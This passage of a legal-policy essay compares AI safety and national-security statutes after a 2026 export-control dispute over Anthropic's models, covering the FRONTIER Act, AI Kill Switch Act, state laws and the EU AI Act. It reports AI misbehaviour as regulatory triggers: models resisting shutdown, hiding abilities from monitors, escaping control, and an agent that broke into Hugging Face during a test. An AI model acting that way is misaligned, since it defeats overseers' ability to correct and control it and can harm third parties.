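Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have covered them even if Anthropic had managed to maintain access for Americans. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

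Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Because ECRA is exempt from most APA review, Legion would probably have to meet the "clear and mandatory" test that the textile company Changji Esquel failed.

Legion's most promising claim may be that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which ECRA generally protects from control. The claim at least rests on a statutory prohibition, but a judge would still have to decide whether software that writes code belongs in the same category as a book.

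No court appears to have ruled on the controls. Lutnick withdrew them a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to stop. The government could now argue that the case is moot. Legion would answer that Lutnick expressly kept the right to bring the controls back.

### A safety complaint under a security statute

The episode can be read as a product-safety dispute that officials handled under an export law because they had no safety law to use. The facts support much of this reading. Amazon had found a weakness in a product's safeguards, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the product, and the dispute ended when Anthropic changed it. No federal safety statute let officials order a fix or a withdrawal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce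 Department may be limited to private, one-off orders.

The order also shows that an export law is poorly suited to protecting public safety. It sorted users by citizenship, which a safety regulator would have had no reason to do. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the flaw unfixed, while a hospital in Denmark lost access. The order protected people from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not comply without cutting off everyone.

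But the complaint also raised a national security concern. A foreign intelligence service that uses a model to break into American networks is a proper concern of export law, and ECRA's policy statement mentions attacks on critical infrastructure. If that was the real concern, the department chose the right kind of statute but wrote an order that was much too broad.

The lack of a safety statute was also partly the administration's choice. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the President had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic accepts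 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a clear statutory process.

Such a process might still have taken Fable 5 offline. The government already tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but no published standard links a test result to a restriction. A statute could set one, and could require officials to show the company their evidence and let a judge review it. The four House members sought much the same things when they asked what evaluations the department had used, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide.

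The department instead settled the matter by private agreement. According to Thomas and colleagues, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". A safety regulator might well attach similar conditions to a product licence, but here Anthropic would face another export control for breaking them.

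## Which ground AI laws and bills choose

Anthropic wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and by the end of 2026 several people had drafted versions of one. The drafts differ on what counts as unsafe, which department decides, and whether a judge acts before or after the department does. None was law in early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core ideas or on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

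The table compares five federal measures. The first is an executive order that President Trump issued in June. Two are bipartisan House bills from July. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The last two are drafts, one by Senate negotiators and one by Anthropic.

| Measure | Stated ground | Harm that triggers the power | Agency | Strongest power | Who reviews it |
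|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | National security | None, because companies take part by choice | Several | None over developers | Nothing to review |
| FRONTIER Act | None stated, but the harms are to life and property | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce | Suspend development, release or internal use | The department, then a federal trial court in Washington |
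| AI Kill Switch Act | None stated | An incident that has happened, such as 10 deaths or a model resisting shutdown | Homeland Security | Shut the system down | The department, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Senate draft | Preventing catastrophic risk | The government judges a model unsafe | Undecided | Block a release | A federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety and security | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce | Ask a judge to halt a model | A federal judge in Washington, before the halt |

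Neither House bill has a purpose clause, so a court would have to infer the ground from the harms listed and the department chosen. In their press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors promise to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and to keep the country "the global leader in AI". The second aim resembles ECRA's leadership test, but it is not among the findings an official would have to make.

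### A voluntary scheme

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a framework in which developers can work with federal agencies on national security assessments. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The President had little choice but to make the framework voluntary, because an executive order can direct agencies but cannot require a private company to submit a model for testing without a statute behind it.

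The scheme gave officials no way to require a fix, and ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls against Anthropic. The accord that Trump and several technology executives signed in September is also voluntary. It relies mostly on internal and external auditors, though AP notes that it left open the possibility of regulation.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the June order. The House draft that became the FRONTIER Act appeared at about the same time.

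### The FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The Texas company's model, at 3 × 10^26, would qualify. The duties then grow with the size of the developer, measured over the previous three years:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of its weights.
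- A *large* developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed.

The verifier must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. The bill therefore allows a very useful model to pose more risk than a less useful one. In nuclear law, by contrast, a plant "is no safer because it is needed".

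A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

1. *Provisional order.* On a preliminary determination, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. *Hearing.* The developer has ten days to ask for one, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The department must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
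3. *Final order.* This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. *Court review.* The federal trial court in Washington may set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must also state the conditions for ending it, which Anthropic's customers could not find out in June. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

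However, the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so under this bill the whole June episode could have begun and ended without a judge examining it.

The word "imminent" is also less restrictive than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is merely "foreseeable and material". Read literally, these definitions would cover a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away. A judge might well require something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words about when the harm must be likely to occur.

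The flaw in Fable 5 seems unlikely to have met the test, because the Secretary would have had to find a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, and the flaw involved only a few minor software flaws. Anthropic's other defence, that competing models could find the same flaws, would be less secure. The definition covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", but the separate exclusion for public information applies only when people can get it from somewhere other than another large AI model. A company could thus lose that exclusion if the only other source were a competitor's equally dangerous model.

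One clause makes these emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model "on the ground that" it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In his June letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, so the Commerce Department could argue that the clause would not have blocked the letter. The company would answer that the real reason was the danger of the model itself, but it would need evidence of pretext like what Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case. The clause would stop officials from using export law in place of safety law only if judges examined whether the stated reason was the real one.

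A foreign army that used an American model to plan its supply lines might gain a real advantage without any single incident that killed 50 people. The FRONTIER Act would not treat that as a catastrophic risk and would leave the concern entirely to other statutes.

### A kill switch at Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act. CISA, the cyber security agency whose chemical plant programme ended in 2023, would have to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off users or shut the whole system down.

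The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Texas company's training run would take about 84 million chip-hours even at peak speed, so it would exceed the $100 million threshold at any market price above about $1.19 an hour for an H200. The bill would not cover a start-up with no revenue, however dangerous its model was.

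Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026) carries a press description of the bill as aimed at models that pose an unacceptable risk to "public safety or national security". The text has no such test. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a *covered incident* has occurred, which means one of these:

- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
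- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last three require no injury, so this is a safety law that treats a near miss as enough. That is a sensible way around the lack of an accident record, because a system that evades its monitors is evidence of danger, just as a cracked pipe is at a reactor. But the definition of lost control is very wide. AI systems often do things their operators didn't intend, and the definition would cover a model that wrongly deletes a file as well as one that escapes.

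The emergency power also applies only after an incident, so Homeland Security could not have used it to act on Amazon's report about Fable 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a second gap. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing. A regulator could argue that the break-in was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's computers, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by saying so in the bill.

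A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no standard of review, so the ordinary test under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably apply. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day.

### The Senate draft, Anthropic's draft and other proposals

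Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a *duty of care*, an idea from the law of negligence. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account that the government could also block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in a federal court. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, but by mid-September the negotiators had published neither its text nor a numerical threshold. They were still arguing about who would run the tests. Cruz described the subject as biological and nuclear threats, which either public safety or national security could cover.

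Anthropic's draft would go furthest in protecting developers from the executive branch. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft builds on a framework the company published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would review these developers regularly.

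The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, having faced both the Pentagon's label and the export letter in one year. But the rule resembles existing law. Under the chemicals law, EPA can already go to a district court over an imminent hazard, and judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they must. A stronger objection is that a judge who hears only a few days of technical evidence may hesitate to halt a product used by millions, and the harm could be irreversible.

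The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would impose requirements where the June order relied on cooperation. Its name suggests national security as its ground, and Mills treats it as part of a federal turn towards national security.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from two other members, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes the sponsors' summary, which defines superintelligence partly by its ability to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Under this definition the model itself is the adversary, so there is little or no difference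 between an accident and an attack.

### Model thresholds and company thresholds

The drafters could have limited the scope of their bills by training compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the best case against this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computing power on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. A training-compute threshold does not count the computing power a developer uses after training.

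Counting the operations is also hard, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing power that one model used to write practice material for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research. Their argument is strong for audits and reporting, because a large developer's practices affect all its models. It is weaker for an emergency order, where the regulator has to name a particular model and explain what is wrong with it.

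The FRONTIER Act follows this division fairly closely. Most of its heavier duties depend on company size, while an emergency order can apply to any developer that has trained a frontier model. The bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not add a small but dangerous model later. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, which would give the department more flexibility and companies less certainty.

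### State laws and the police power

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three laws use the police power. California's, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors used almost the same words.

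SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no California official can block a model under this law. New York's version, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

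A biological attack that killed Californians would meet California's definition whoever organised it, including a foreign government. But California could not forbid a developer to serve Chinese customers on the ground that this would strengthen China's army, because the Constitution gives Congress power over defence and foreign commerce and forbids states to make treaties or, without Congress's consent, to keep troops in peacetime.

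The Supreme Court has enforced that boundary even when states were regulating ordinary state matters. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), it barred Oregon from applying an inheritance law that made probate judges assess conditions in communist countries. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma when they bid for state contracts, because Congress had given the President control of sanctions on that country. A state AI law that sorted users by nationality would be open to the same challenge.

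The more immediate constitutional objection to the state laws is that they burden interstate commerce, since a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on this and other grounds. Such challenges might not succeed, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. An executive order also does not itself override a state law. Lieu's office replied at the time that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws".

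The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

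Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary, under which federal law would displace only less protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu also opposes barring states from exceeding federal protections, and is drafting a testing bill that would set a federal minimum.

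The choice of ground matters more to this argument than the two sides usually admit. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would leave states free to legislate outside areas with a "clear national security nexus", which it lists as cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; and loss of control. These are nearly all the dangers that the state frontier laws address. If Congress calls them matters of national security, states lose most of their claim to regulate them, although the people at risk live there. ARI would limit states this way only after Congress had enacted a strong federal framework. In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the opposite choice for radioactive materials, using its health-and-safety authority so that states could enforce the rules.

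### The European division of powers

The European Union has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty, so, like an American agency, it must identify a legal basis for its rules. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make its internal market work. The Act's rules on personal data rest on Article 16.

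Article 114 is a power to regulate the EU's market, but it requires the Commission's proposals to aim for a high level of health, safety, environmental and consumer protection. The AI Act therefore aims both at free trade in AI within the EU and at protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that extended to ashtrays and parasols in cafés, because banning those did nothing to help trade between countries. A safety rule based on Article 114 must therefore also remove a real obstacle to the market.

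The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Texas company trained its model with 30 times the European threshold. If the company offered the model in Europe, it would have to evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The European Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice reviews such fines.

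Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France can buy the Texas company's model for its army without following the Act, but the company must follow it when selling the same model to a French hospital. The exclusion has limits. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that a member state could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it ordered telephone companies to keep customers' data.

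The EU regulates exports under a third power, its authority over foreign trade. Its 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common list of controlled goods, software and technology, but national authorities decide on licences, and a member state may add its own controls for public security or human rights reasons. The Commission could therefore fine a company for failing to secure its model weights adequately, while French or German officials decided whether it could export controlled technology to Brazil.

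This arrangement makes it hard for the Commission to do what Lutnick did in June. A Commission official who thought a model unsafe would have to use the AI Act's procedure and could not use a national export power instead. The arrangement's weakness is coordination, because the Commission has power over the model but the officials with secret intelligence about an attack work for the member states. The AI Act partly addresses this by counting harm to "public security" as a systemic risk.

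### New names for the safety institutes

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It remained part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament had given it no power to compel a test or stop a release, and the renaming did not change that.

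The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name dropped the word "safety", but national security testing remained a central task. The Center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It still had no statute of its own. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the House draft of June 2026 would have authorised it by statute and funded it.

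The renamings show political priorities but do not change anyone's legal duties. British ministers who want a binding power on security grounds must rely on other laws, such as the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block the purchase of an AI company but not the release of its model.

### The case for a safety statute

A safety statute would let a regulator act on a dangerous model wherever its users live. The regulator could act whether a hospital lost its records to a Russian spy, an Ohio teenager or a model acting without instructions. The regulator would normally publish its reasons and answer to a court, and states could help with enforcement.

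The most serious objection is that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to measure the risk. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Under a statute like the one in the benzene case, a regulator might spend years failing to show a significant risk. Congress can avoid this by choosing a different standard. The pathogen law's standard is only the "potential" for severe harm, and the FRONTIER Act's is a foreseeable risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that one of the main purposes of early regulation is to gather the missing evidence, which supports a statute that starts with reporting and tests.

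A safety regulator would also be badly placed to judge whether a rival state had gained a military advantage, and changing the standard of proof would not solve that problem.

### The case for a security statute

Officials worry most about weapons and cyberattacks, and the people who know most about both work in defence and intelligence. They can compare a model's abilities with secret information about what foreign governments can already do. A security statute may also be easier to pass. Bullock observes that senior Trump administration officials dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, then changed their position after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

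A law based on national security can regulate domestic deployment rather than exports. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a Senate bill that would have created an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones inside the United States. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

The objection to security as a ground is that it tends to loosen every other part of a control. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because the subject was security, and ECRA bars most court review altogether. A government that is also a customer may find it hard to separate the danger of a model from its irritation with the supplier. Congress could write stricter procedures into a security statute, as it did when it made the Pentagon consider less intrusive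 measures. But a law limited to adversaries would still leave out accidents, such as an AI system shutting off a city's water by mistake.

### The case for a combined statute

The argument for naming both grounds is that officials cannot always tell in time which one applies. A regulator who learns that someone has copied a model's weights will not know for weeks whether the thief is a criminal gang or a foreign army. Under a single statute covering both grounds, the regulator could act at once.

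*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, shows what this might look like. It draws on the regulation of nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Civilian standards experts, the nuclear laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI within six months, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal overseers do at large banks and nuclear plants. Pooling expertise is sensible, but a common scale will be harder to agree on for AI than for microbes. Biosafety levels depend on how an organism spreads and what it does to people, whereas an AI model's abilities can change with the software around it and the time it has to work on a problem.

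The main danger of a combined statute is that officials will choose whichever ground brings the least scrutiny. The Pentagon used two supply chain statutes against Anthropic on much the same facts. It lost under one and won under the other. If the safety part of an AI law required published evidence and the security part did not, a department with weak evidence would have an incentive to call its concern a security matter.

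Congress could reduce the temptation by requiring the same written finding and court review for both grounds, and by letting a judge see classified evidence privately when the government relies on it. It could also define each ground separately, as Parliament did for Britain's nuclear regulator. That would take more drafting, and more committees would have to agree. The Kill Switch Act is already before the House Homeland Security Committee, while the FRONTIER Act would send its reports to the commerce and judiciary committees. AP reports that senators had not yet decided whether AI should have its own committee.
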